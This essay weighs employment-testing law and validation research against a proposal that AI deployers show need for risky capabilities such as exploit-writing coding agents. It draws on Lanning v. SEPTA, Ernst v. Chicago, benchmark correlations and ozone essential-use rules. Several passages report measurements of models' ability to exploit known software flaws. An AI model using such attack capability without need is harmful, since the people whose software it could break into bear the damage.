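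*Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply by Sackett's team to a related critique, clarifies that the team endorses correcting for range restriction when researchers have the necessary information. That narrows the disagreement to what information is good enough and how much restriction the older studies had.

Most of the evidence on ability tests comes from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests from the US Department of Labor. Hunter had no applicant data for these studies, so in 1983 he pooled the scores of workers in many different jobs and treated their spread as that of applicants. This gave a ratio of workers' spread to applicants' spread of 0.67. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, responds to critics who still rely on that ratio. It cites a 2019 re-analysis by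 Jesús Salgado and Silvia Moscoso, who obtained 0.77 from technical reports on the same studies. Reducing the pooled spread by 10%, to allow for similarity among applicants, raises the ratio to 0.86. In a newer set of GATB studies, covering about 38,000 people, the same method puts the applicants' spread only 6% above the workers'.

The table applies these ratios to the warehouse's correlation of 0.35.

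| Source of the spread ratio | Ratio | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter's 1983 analysis | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Salgado and Moscoso's re-analysis | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| The re-analysis, with the pooled spread reduced by 10% | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Newer GATB studies, with the same reduction | 0.94 | 0.36 |

These re-analyses give good reason to think that 0.51 was too high. They also support the critics' point that leaving out the correction makes the estimates too low. A ratio of 0.86 would raise Sackett's estimate for ability tests from 0.31 to about 0.35, a noticeable increase but still far below 0.51.

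The two sides also disagree about a 1984 review of validation studies by Neal Schmitt and colleagues. Oh and colleagues cite its finding that predictive and concurrent studies produce roughly equal observed correlations as evidence that restriction is similar in both. Sackett and colleagues point out that the review separated predictive studies that used the test for hiring from those that did not. For ability tests, the average correlation was 0.26 in predictive studies that used the test for hiring, 0.30 in those that did not, and 0.34 in concurrent studies. Restriction should be greatest when the test is used for hiring, which is consistent with the lower correlation in those studies.

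In a more direct comparison, researchers gave the same assessment to about 2,900 applicants and about 2,900 current workers at two large financial institutions. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing*, a test vendor's summary, reports no significant difference between the two groups' correlations. Correcting the current workers' results for range restriction would probably have overstated the test's validity for applicants. The result covers one assessment in one industry, so it may not hold for ability tests in general.

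#### Newer jobs and better criteria

The data behind the 1998 estimate for ability tests were all at least 50 years old when Sackett and colleagues wrote. They report a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after. The researchers who did the newer analysis suggest that ability now explains less of overall performance because fewer people work in manufacturing and more jobs involve teamwork.

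Two critics, Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, suspected that the newer studies came disproportionately from researchers promoting rival tests. Sackett's team, which shares a member with the team behind the newer analysis, compared studies that found a new test added predictive value with studies that did not. It found no difference between the two groups in how well the ability tests predicted job performance.

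Other objections concern the criterion. Jeffrey Cucina and Theodore Hayes note that ability tests predict how well people shoot a handgun better than they predict supervisors' ratings of overall performance. They argue that ratings may miss part of what makes a good worker. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusions apply only to such ratings. Ability tests had long been strong predictors of success in training, but nobody had yet rechecked those results for the same error in range correction.

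Later work suggests that supervisors' ratings may make the tests look considerably less useful than they are. *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* discusses a 2024 analysis by Foster and colleagues, who isolated the part of each rating that reflects the worker rather than the supervisor. Eight common selection tests explained more of the differences between workers on that part alone than even the most optimistic earlier estimates had suggested.

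Researchers still dispute Sackett's conclusions. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, called them premature and said that they depended on too many subjective decisions. Two years later, six of the critics jointly defended the tests' continued use (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, 2025). Both sides accept that the tests predict job performance to some degree, and an employer could probably use either side's figures to show that a test is job-related.

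Whether the employer needs the test is a separate question. Sackett and colleagues calculated how well a set of six hiring methods, including ability tests and structured interviews, predicts performance with and without the ability test. On the older estimates, removing the ability test lowers the correlation from 0.66 to 0.46, but on the revised estimates it lowers it only from 0.61 to 0.56. The gap between average Black and white scores is also wider on ability tests than on any other method they compared, at 0.79 standard deviations, against 0.23 for structured interviews. An employer could therefore drop the ability test, lose little accuracy and reduce the adverse impact of its hiring.

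*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix (2024)* similarly concludes that the debate over balancing validity and diversity should move on from ability tests to other methods. The same kind of comparison would be useful for the booking company. The filtered agent might maintain the software almost as well as the unfiltered one, even if the ability to write attacks helps when considered alone.

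### Can an employer rely on someone else's study?

Until the 1970s, most industrial psychologists believed that a test's validity depended on the workplace, even among jobs that looked identical. According to DeGeest and Schmidt's *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (2011), each employer therefore needed its own expensive study, and studies of similar tests kept producing conflicting results. *Validity generalisation* is the claim that most of this conflict came from chance and flaws in the studies, so a test that predicts performance in some workplaces will also predict it in others.

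DeGeest and Schmidt illustrate the claim with 16 studies of one clerical test in different organisations. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant. Chance explained 98% of the variation in the correlations, because the samples were small, with between 30 and 323 people. If the true correlation is 0.20, the result will usually fall between −0.17 and 0.52 in a study of 30 people, and between 0.09 and 0.30 in a study of 323. Someone reading the studies one at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that the test worked in some offices and failed in others. After correction, the test had an average validity of 0.32, with almost no difference between organisations.

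Hunter's work on 425 GATB studies supported the same conclusion on a much larger scale, as most of the variation again came from chance. But the test predicted performance better in some jobs than in others. DeGeest and Schmidt give corrected figures from 0.74 in the most mentally demanding jobs to 0.39 in unskilled jobs. These figures include corrections for range restriction, so the dispute over those corrections affects them too.

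The modest version of the claim is that a test that predicts performance in a given type of job will have at least some useful validity for that type of job in other workplaces. According to Schmidt and colleagues, psychologists had widely accepted this for ability tests by 1993. The strong version is that, for any given job and type of ability test, the workplace makes no real difference to validity.

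Schmidt and colleagues tested the strong version on a large database. Improved methods raised the share of variation that they could attribute to chance and other flaws from 70% to 82%. They argued that errors they could not correct for, such as mistakes in calculation or typing, could account for the rest. They also cited two sets of studies that repeated the same test for the same job in the same organisation. The results still varied about as much as results from different workplaces usually do. This is strong evidence that chance can produce large differences, but it cannot show that the remaining 18% is all error.

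The figures from 2022 leave more room for real differences between settings. Ability tests would have a validity below 0.13 in about one setting in ten, and the validity of structured interviews would range from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Sackett and colleagues suggest that part of this variation reflects how well employers design and run their procedures. In assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated tasks, ratings predict performance better when psychologists and managers rate the candidates together than when either group rates them alone. So an employer that buys a structured interview can't assume its validity will match the average of 0.42. Sackett and colleagues treat such averages as a guide to which methods are worth trying, and think that an employer's own study still has value.

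The Guidelines, published a year after Schmidt and Hunter's first paper on validity generalisation, allow an employer to rely on a criterion-related study from elsewhere only if the study clearly shows that the test is valid and job analyses show that workers in both places do substantially the same major tasks. The study should also examine fairness for the main groups in the employer's labour market. Sales literature, testimonials and a test's popularity do not count as evidence. A publisher's own studies can count, but the employer is still responsible for showing that they apply to its jobs.

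If the modest version of validity generalisation is right, the rule on matching tasks is stricter than necessary for tests of general ability. It makes more sense for narrow skills, whose value depends on the worker's tasks. A study might show that penetration testers do better work with an agent that can write attacks. Under a similar rule, the booking company could not use that study to justify the same agent, because its engineers repair software rather than break into it.

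## How much of an ability counts as necessary?

A validation study can show that people who score higher on a test tend to do better work. An employer that rejects everyone below a certain score is also claiming that those people cannot do the job well enough. The central question in *Lanning v. SEPTA*, a dispute over a running test for transit police, was whether evidence for the first claim also proves the second.

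### A mile and a half in twelve minutes

The Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) runs Philadelphia's subways, buses and elevated trains. In 1989 it began overhauling its police force, which grew from 96 officers to about 200. Officers patrolled alone and on foot, and sometimes had to run several blocks to help a colleague. SEPTA wanted fitter officers, so in 1991 it hired Paul Davis, an exercise physiologist, to design a test.

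The Third Circuit's *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), the first of two appeal decisions in the case, describes how Davis chose the cutoff. He rode the trains with officers for about twenty hours, then asked twenty experienced officers what the work demanded. They estimated that an officer carrying all the usual equipment should cover a mile in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected this because he thought anyone could do it. Sharf (1999), in *Third Circuit's Lanning v. SEPTA Decision*, quotes a Justice Department brief in which Davis calls it a "ridiculous pace" that even his grandmother could probably have managed.

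Davis first decided that the job required an aerobic capacity of 50 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. He lowered the standard to 42.5 after realising that 50 would have a "draconian" effect on women. Applicants had to show this capacity by running 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, although Davis knew that officers never had to do so on duty. The officers' own estimate corresponds to a capacity of about 33.5, or running 1.5 miles in 15 minutes 40 seconds, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*.

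In 1993 and 1996, 55.6% of men and 6.7% of women passed the run. The women's pass rate was 12% of the men's, far below the four-fifths (80%) line. SEPTA conceded the adverse impact, so it had to justify the test.

Its main evidence came from statisticians it hired after the women sued. They found that officers with higher aerobic capacity made more arrests and won more commendations, but the relationship was weak. The Justice Department's brief puts the correlation with arrests for serious crimes at 0.107. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 53% of officers with above-average capacity would make an above-average number of such arrests, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

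One of SEPTA's experts testified that SEPTA could justify any cutoff because arrests rose steadily with aerobic capacity, so a higher cutoff would always bring in officers who made more arrests. The trial judge ruled for SEPTA in 1998.

### The minimum-qualifications rule

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, sent the case back by a vote of two to one. It held that a cutoff with adverse impact must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question". A study showing that "more is better" might prove that aerobic capacity was related to the job, but it could not justify a particular cutoff. Otherwise, the court reasoned, an employer could exclude nearly all women from any physical job by setting the cutoff high enough. For example, a delivery company could keep raising its strength requirement because stronger workers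 deliver faster.

The court allowed a rare exception for a test that covers nearly the whole job. For example, an employer hiring typists might rank them by typing-test scores, even if the ranking had an adverse impact. But police work also calls for judgement, intelligence and experience. SEPTA's main justification was emergency runs, and patrol officers made only about two of those a year on average.

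Judge Weis dissented, arguing that employers should face a lighter burden when public safety is at stake. He relied on *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), in which the court held that the employer's burden falls as the risk from an unqualified worker rises. United required its flight officers to have a college degree and 500 hours of flying experience. The majority in *Lanning* replied that its rule already covered safety, because an officer who endangers the public is not doing the job successfully.

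When SEPTA asked the Supreme Court to take the case, it complained that the rule would reduce hiring standards to the lowest common denominator. The Department of Justice answered that the qualifications have to be the minimum for *successful* performance, so an employer doesn't have to accept barely tolerable work.

A hospital that wanted an unfiltered coding agent to protect its network could make an argument like Weis's. Under the majority's rule, the network's importance would raise the standard for successful protection, but the hospital would still have to show that a filtered agent did not meet that standard.

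### Workers who do the job without the required ability

There was evidence that serving officers failed the test and still did their jobs. The trial judge had dismissed it as irrelevant, but the Third Circuit told him to consider it. SEPTA had tested its own officers since 1991, and over about a year in the mid-1990s, 10% of those in their twenties and 55% of those in their fifties failed. By 1996, 86% of officers met the standard. SEPTA had never checked whether the officers who failed had done their work worse. It had promoted and commended some of them, and had never disciplined an officer for being physically unable to do the job.

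In 1991, because of a clerical error, SEPTA also hired a woman who had failed the run. She became a decorated officer, was repeatedly nominated for Officer of the Year and was one of the force's two defensive tactics instructors.

The Supreme Court of Canada decided a similar case in the same year, *British Columbia (Public Service Employee Relations Commission) v. BCGSEU* (1999). Tawney Meiorin had fought forest fires in British Columbia for three years, with a satisfactory record according to the law firm Emond Harnden, when the province introduced four fitness tests. She passed three but took 49.4 seconds too long to run 2.5 kilometres, Canadian HR Reporter says, and lost her job. The court unanimously restored her to it. The province had adopted the standard in good faith and for a purpose connected to the work, but according to a summary by vLex it had not shown that the standard was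 reasonably necessary for safe and efficient firefighting.

Researchers sometimes find the same mismatch when they watch people work. *A Quantitative Analysis of Internal and External Loads in Aviation Firefighting* describes 15 airport firefighters who completed a simulated rescue. Two of them had an aerobic capacity below the suggested minimum for firefighters, yet both finished in a suitable time.

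Such cases disprove a claim that nobody below the cutoff can do the work. They are weaker evidence of how reliably such people do it, particularly in rare emergencies. An unfit SEPTA officer might go months without an emergency run, and an experienced officer may have learned to manage without speed. The absence of discipline for officers who failed the test is also weak evidence, because their union had successfully challenged SEPTA's attempt to punish them. The promotions are harder to dismiss, because SEPTA chose to make them.

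The closest equivalent for the booking company would be firms that already maintain similar software with filtered agents. If those firms' software is as secure as that of firms with unfiltered agents, the company would need to explain how its own work differs.

### Why SEPTA won in 2002

The trial judge held a further five-day hearing and again ruled for SEPTA. This time the Third Circuit agreed, in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002). The majority relied on studies that compared people who passed the run with people who failed it. In one, those who passed had success rates of 70% to 90% on 12 job standards, while those who failed had rates of 5% to 20%. In another, 84% of those who passed could carry out an emergency assist, compared with 14% of those who failed.

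Nobody had defined "minimum qualifications necessary". The women argued that the cutoff was too high if some people below it could do at least certain critical tasks. The majority objected that under this reading, even a 1% chance of success would invalidate the test. It interpreted minimum qualifications as those that made someone "likely to be able to do the job". It accepted that SEPTA could not demand a predicted success rate of 100%, but thought it reasonable to ask for a rate above 5% to 20%. The majority also noted that nearly all the women who trained for the run could pass it.

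In dissent, Judge McKee asked where the line should fall between 20% and 100%, and why. He compared Davis's choice of 42.5 to Goldilocks choosing a bed, with 33.5 too low, 50 too high and 42.5 just right. In his view, SEPTA's experts had measured the effects of a cutoff Davis had already chosen and had never looked for the minimum.

McKee also doubted that SEPTA believed the standard was vital. SEPTA tested applicants up to two and a half years before they started work and did not retest them before they went on patrol. He suggested applying the same standard at the end of police training, which would give women time to reach it and give SEPTA fitter officers.

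One of SEPTA's studies was supposed to estimate the aerobic capacity of the suspects its officers had to chase. Davis recruited 31 people at the University of Maryland's running track while the university team was there. The sample included nine members of the team and ten high-school track stars. SEPTA's side later removed the nine university runners from the results, but most of the remaining 22 were trained athletes.

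FindLaw's *What Defines Business Necessity in the Discrimination Context* argues that the court misapplied its own rule. Under the 1999 decision, the requirement should have failed if someone with a lower aerobic capacity could do the job. The majority was right that "some chance" is an unworkable standard, since almost any cutoff rejects a few people who could have done the job. But the majority's figures do not show that 12 minutes was the minimum, because the group that failed includes people who were far slower. An applicant who takes 12 minutes 10 seconds may perform almost as well as one who takes 11 minutes 50.

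### Why the data cannot choose the cutoff

Suppose applicants' aerobic capacities are spread evenly from 30 to 50, and their chance of completing an emergency run rises steadily from 10% at the bottom of the range to 90% at the top. The table shows what a study would find with three different cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Applicants rejected | Average success of those who pass | Average success of those who fail | Chance of success exactly at the cutoff |
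|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| 40 | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 45 | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% |

At all three cutoffs, those who pass do better than those who fail by 40 percentage points, so a study that compared only the two groups would support each cutoff equally well. The cutoffs differ in how many people they exclude and in how likely the weakest applicant who passes is to complete the run. An employer can measure both, but can't settle by measurement whether a 50% chance is good enough. That depends on what happens when an officer arrives too late and on how much harm the employer does by turning people away.

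A small increase in a cutoff can exclude many more people. UK firefighters still have to meet a minimum of 42.3, almost the same as SEPTA's. *Scoping review of UK female-firefighters, physical fitness and occupational performance* pooled direct measurements of women firefighters and found an average of 44.4, with a standard deviation of 5.5. If their capacities follow a bell curve, about 35% fall below the minimum, and a minimum of 40 would exclude about 21%. According to the review, its estimates rest on small samples.

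Some tasks have a natural cutoff. A stockroom worker can either reach the top shelf or not, and any extra height is of no use. In *Smith v. City of Des Moines* (1996), an age-discrimination case that the Department of Justice discusses in its brief, the court upheld an aerobic standard for firefighters because the evidence showed it was the minimum needed to complete a simulation of firefighting. But someone still had to decide how demanding the simulation should be.

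Courts have disagreed about how much to trust an expert to make such decisions. The Third Circuit held in 1999 that an expert's judgement alone could not justify SEPTA's cutoff. In the same year, according to the Department's brief, another appeals court upheld a basic skills test for California teachers and allowed its cutoffs to rest on a "professional estimate" of the ability required.

The Third Circuit faced a similar choice in 2007, when a driver who had lost his job over a murder conviction more than forty years old challenged SEPTA's policy on criminal convictions. The court ruled against him, but according to Reentry Net (2007), it required such a policy to distinguish accurately between applicants who pose "an unacceptable level of risk" and those who do not. Better predictions of reoffending would help an employer apply that standard, but they would not determine which level of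 risk is unacceptable.

### Does more ability always help?

Data could supply a cutoff if performance stopped improving above some level of ability. In *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings* (2011), Arneson, Sackett and Beatty looked for such a level in four large data sets on cognitive ability and found none. Performance kept rising with ability throughout the range, and the relationship was often stronger at the top than at the bottom.

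According to NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011), the four data sets covered 170,286 people, but only one measured performance at work, using ratings of US soldiers from the late 1980s. The other three compared test scores with college grades. The results are good evidence against a general ceiling on the value of cognitive ability, but they don't show whether a particular job has one.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) shows, using this century's studies of ability tests, that a steady relationship between ability and job performance can also be weak. An employer could be right that more ability always helps and still gain little by raising its cutoff.

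Researchers are less sure that other traits follow the same pattern. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012) discusses doubts that job performance rises in a straight line with personality traits. If it doesn't, the highest scorers may not be the best workers, and the common practice of hiring from the top score down may be mistaken.

SEPTA's own figures also showed no clear relationship between capacity and arrests. Officers with a capacity below 37 averaged 13.6 arrests, and those at 48 or above averaged 13.9. McKee pointed to a study in which officers with a capacity of 33 made more arrests for serious crimes than officers at 44 or 46. Arrests are a poor measure of police work, since SEPTA generally wanted its officers to calm a situation without arresting anyone, but SEPTA's experts had chosen that measure.

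If performance hardly changes with an ability, the employer has little reason to require it. If performance rises in a straight line with the ability, every increase helps, but no level is an obvious minimum. The booking company might find that its coding agents fix slightly more bugs each time they get better at writing attacks. It would still have to say how many bugs an acceptable agent must fix, then check whether a filtered agent fixes that many.

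### When the test is harder than the job

The job limits what an employer can call acceptable performance. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (2016), five experienced paramedics challenged a physical test that had kept them out of the Chicago Fire Department. The department had hired paramedics without a physical test from the 1970s until 2000. Over the next nine years, 98% of the men who took the test passed, compared with 60% of the women.

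Chicago's consultant, Deborah Gebhardt, designed the test by studying 52 of the city's paramedics who had volunteered. They were stronger than usual for paramedics. The men lifted an average of 282 pounds in a leg-lift test, for example, compared with 245 pounds in a study of several hundred other paramedics.

Gebhardt first planned to compare the volunteers' strength with ratings of their work by supervisors and colleagues. The women's average rating was 90% to 93% of the men's, but their average leg-lift score was only 66% of the men's. The ratings did not support the leg lift as a measure of how well paramedics did their jobs. Gebhardt set the ratings aside, partly because she had them for only 46 people. The court was sceptical of this reason because she had checked the reliability of her replacement measures on 7 to 18 people.

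The replacements were three "work samples", exercises meant to imitate the job. Volunteers carried equipment up and down stairs, pushed a dummy in a wheeled chair over a ramp, and repeatedly lifted a weighted stretcher. Three of the strength and fitness tests correlated well with the work samples, so Chicago screened applicants with those three tests. But it had never shown that the work samples measured what paramedics do. The court called this "a statistical form of self-affirmation", because Chicago had only shown that people who did well on one of its tests did well on another.

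The stretcher exercise was the clearest mismatch with the job. Each volunteer lifted the stretcher alone up to 13 times, holding it for 20 seconds each time, as the weight increased from 90 pounds to a maximum of 220. Chicago's paramedics normally lift in pairs, so lifting 220 pounds alone is like two people lifting a 440-pound patient. Only about 14% of their patients weigh 260 pounds or more, and about 80% of their carries are shorter than 100 feet. The chair exercise was also doubtful, since the women presented evidence that Chicago's hospitals have no ramps and that paramedics do not take patients into the hospitals in such chairs.

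Carrying equipment on stairs did resemble the work, but the court rejected this exercise as unreliable. It compared the scores' reliability of 0.503 to a coin toss. The court misread this figure, which is the correlation between people's scores on two attempts, not the probability that the exercise is reliable. Supervisors' ratings are often little more reliable. The mismatch with the job is a much stronger reason for rejecting Chicago's study.

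The court ordered judgment for the women on their disparate-impact claim. It did not decide whether Chicago had set the right cutoff, because it rejected the test before reaching that question. But it cited *Lanning* and described the minimum requirement as "adequacy, not superiority".

The booking company could repeat Chicago's mistake by testing coding agents in a hacking competition. Agents that write better attacks would probably score higher, but a competition that rewards breaking into unfamiliar systems would demand far more attack-writing than the repairs the company's software needs.

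## Does the comparison between hiring tests and AI capabilities hold?

Chicago's physical test turned away women who could have worked as paramedics. If the booking company buys an agent that can write attacks, it mainly endangers people whose software the agent could break into. In both cases, an organisation asks for more ability than its work may require, and much of the harm falls on other people. The organisation has little reason to look for a less harmful option, because it would pay for the search and outsiders would get most of the benefit.

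The organisation also holds much of the evidence. SEPTA had records of how well officers who failed the run did their jobs, which no applicant could have collected. Only the booking company knows how often its engineers need a working attack to confirm a repair. But the developer knows more about the agent. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that developers are especially well placed to assess a model's dangerous capabilities before deployment. Showing that a capability is needed would therefore require evidence from both the deployer and the developer, whereas an employer can often study its test on its own workers.

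The remedies are similar too. An employer that cannot justify a test can still hire people. SEPTA, for example, could have lowered its cutoff or moved the run to the end of police training. A booking company that failed to show that it needed the capability could still use AI to maintain its software, but it would have to switch to the filtered agent or request narrower access, such as for the one engineer who checks the most serious repairs.

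Anderljung and Hazell warn that restricting AI capabilities may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. The ability to find and exploit software flaws, for example, also helps people who defend software. They think restrictions are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. Requiring deployers to show need could help with the targeting by exempting those that would lose most from a restriction, such as a penetration-testing firm.

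### Where the comparison breaks down

Title VII relies heavily on the people a test has harmed, both to challenge it and to find a better alternative. Rejected applicants know they were rejected, and they can sue. The women in *Lanning* could name the test that excluded them and count how many others had failed it, and they had a strong reason to challenge SEPTA's studies. A business that suffers a break-in may never learn that an AI system wrote the attack, let alone which company was running it. Before an attack, no particular person has a case to bring. A duty to show that an AI capability is needed would therefore have to make someone else responsible for challenging the deployer's evidence and finding alternatives.

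The harm is also harder to measure than a difference in pass rates. Nobody can calculate as confidently how likely the booking company's agent is to contribute to a serious attack. The chance may be tiny but the damage enormous, so years without an incident would be weak evidence that the risk is small.

Jobs are more stable than the uses of a general-purpose model. A job analyst's list of what a patrol officer does will probably still be accurate next year, while Anderljung and Hazell note that the uses of large models are difficult to foresee. But the job should be compared with the stated use, which an analyst can study in much the same way. The booking company's engineers could record which repairs they make, how they check them and what happens when a check fails. The main difficulty is keeping the agent to that use. An employer that wants to use its warehouse test for office jobs has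 to give it to a new set of applicants, but a deployer can redirect an agent with a single instruction.

An employer can also drop one test and keep the rest of its hiring process, but a deployer gets a trained model as a whole and may be unable to remove one capability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept collections of attack code and malware out of the training data. They still rated its ability to carry out attacks on its own as "competent but clearly bounded". The booking company could honestly say that it has no interest in writing attacks but cannot find a good agent that lacks the ability.

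### When general ability justifies everything

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general ability. Validity generalisation is most plausible for tests of this ability, so an employer can show for almost any job that people with higher scores tend to do better work.

AI models show a similar pattern on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs were positively correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI relies on this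 agreement to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The most recent evidence comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The leaderboard had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, counting the same model at two effort settings as two. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. When Zhu set one of these four aside, models' average scores on the other 11 explained about 77% of the variation in their scores on it.

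Models' ability to write attacks appears to improve along with their other abilities. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how several models did when given two hours to exploit each of 898 known software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, exploited 15 in the intended way, while Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and generally stronger model, exploited 157.

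If abilities rise together, an ordinary validation study could make almost any of them look necessary. Suppose the booking company tests a range of coding agents and finds that general ability correlates at 0.90 with both how well they maintain software and how well they write attacks. Even if attack-writing contributes nothing to maintenance, the two will correlate at 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90) because both depend on general ability. Even seven agents would be enough for a correlation that strong to pass the Guidelines' usual test of statistical significance.

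The company could get the same result for any other ability that follows general ability as closely, including solving chess problems or designing dangerous viruses. A rule that accepted such a correlation as proof of need would justify almost any capability of almost any strong model.

The company could remove the influence of general ability by calculating a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two abilities are related among agents of equal general ability. If *r* is the correlation between maintenance and attack-writing, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with general ability, then:

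partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) ÷ √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If the observed correlation is 0.81, the partial correlation is 0, so measuring attack-writing does not improve the company's prediction of maintenance performance. If it is 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.21, which would be some evidence that attack-writing itself helps. But the company would need to test nearly 90 agents to distinguish that from chance, and few buyers could test so many. Even then, it would have shown that attack-writing is useful without showing that it is needed.

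#### How general is general capability?

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the share of common variation explained by a single factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to establish the size of the drop. This is range restriction in reverse, because a wide range of ability raises the correlations between tests. The agents a company can choose from this year span a much narrower range of ability than a research sample that includes models from 2019, so general capability will be less useful for deciding which one to buy.

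These figures also mostly compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. Zhu cautions that they don't show how well benchmark scores predict performance on real professional tasks. The booking company would still have to test agents on its own software.

Researchers also disagree about why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer can't make a model better at one task without making it better at the rest. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

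The two explanations have different consequences for the booking company. If the deep explanation is right, any agent that maintains software well will also be able to write attacks, and the developer can only block that ability. If the contingent one is right, the developer could leave out attack-writing and lose little else.

Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent explanation. After general capability, the next-largest pattern in its data mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. Its paper on the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also acknowledges that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model may score low on the index and still be very capable in its field. A narrow maintenance agent could therefore be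 a serious alternative even if it ranks low on a general leaderboard. Beam is a reason for caution, because it acquired some attack ability even though its developers withheld attack material.

### Two need tests for dangers to outsiders

Rules on radiation and ozone-depleting chemicals address two of the weaknesses in the comparison with hiring. They protect people who may never know they were at risk, and public authorities apply them in advance, so enforcement doesn't depend on someone being harmed and then suing.

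#### The justification principle

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations shape most national radiation laws, set out the current form of the justification principle in 2007. Under this principle, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm", counting economic and social effects as well as those of the radiation itself.

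In 2010 the British government applied the principle to two designs of nuclear reactor, the AP1000 and the EPR. It found both justified because it judged that the benefits of secure, low-carbon electricity outweighed a small risk to health. The decision concerned the designs in general, and anyone who wanted to build a reactor still needed separate safety and environmental permits.

The principle is best at excluding trivial uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards, for example, treat the frivolous use of radioactive material in toys and jewellery as unjustified. But the Commission requires only a positive net benefit, and considers that finding the best alternative is not the job of radiation authorities. The booking company could therefore pass by showing that its unfiltered agent does more good than harm, even if a filtered one would maintain the software equally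 well. The principle is more useful as a check on deployers that do need a risky capability, because deploying it could still do more harm than good.

#### The essential-use rule

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a rule much closer to a requirement to show need. As its member countries phased out chemicals such as CFCs, they had to decide which uses to exempt. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, which they adopted in 1992, a use is essential only if it is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of ..." and there are "no available technically and economically feasible alternatives or substitutes" that are acceptable for the environment and health.

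Even for an essential use, the parties should allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks are not enough.

The first condition goes further than business necessity. US courts ask whether a test serves the employer's business, but not whether society needs the business. Under the essential-use rule, a hospital that wanted an unfiltered coding agent would have a much better case than the booking company, even if their engineers used it in the same way. A regulator that adopted this condition for AI would have to judge the social value of each deployer's work, which may be harder to defend than judging whether a filtered agent can do the work.

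UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) explains the procedure. A company applies to its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use. A committee of experts reviews the nomination, and the parties vote on it at their annual meeting. In its application, the company has to specify the amount of the chemical and the period, describe the alternatives it investigated and explain why they were inadequate. For most uses, the amount is reviewed every year, and the use's status as essential is reviewed every two years.

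Britain's applications for halons, gases that put out fires, show how the rule could lead a government to change its position. In May 1993 the government told Parliament that six uses, including fire protection in aircraft, locomotives and offshore oil installations, met all the criteria. According to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, these uses would need about 30 tonnes of new halon, while the country had consumed about 1,500 tonnes in 1990. By October, Hansard reports, Britain had withdrawn all six applications because a consortium of users had made recycled halon available.

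In UNEP's *Decision V/14*, the parties then decided that developed countries needed no new halon production for 1994. Alternatives existed for most applications, and banked and recycled stocks could supply the rest. The parties reached the same conclusion for 1995.

Britain had been right about the aircraft. An industry paper, *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world’s existing halon resources*, cites an estimate that commercial aviation will need halons for another 40 to 50 years. But Britain turned out not to need new halon production. The booking company might likewise need a working attack occasionally without needing an agent that can write one every day. It could hire the penetration-testing firm instead.

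According to the handbook, by 2005 the expert panel had recommended exemptions for only four kinds of use: inhalers, certain steps in making rocket motors for the Space Shuttle, laboratory work, and firefighting in Russia with one type of halon. It had declined to recommend others, including the servicing of refrigeration equipment. The rule probably also discouraged weak applications. *Finding essentiality feasible* (Cousins, De Witt and colleagues, 2021) reports that no country applied for an exemption for luxury, leisure or decorative products.

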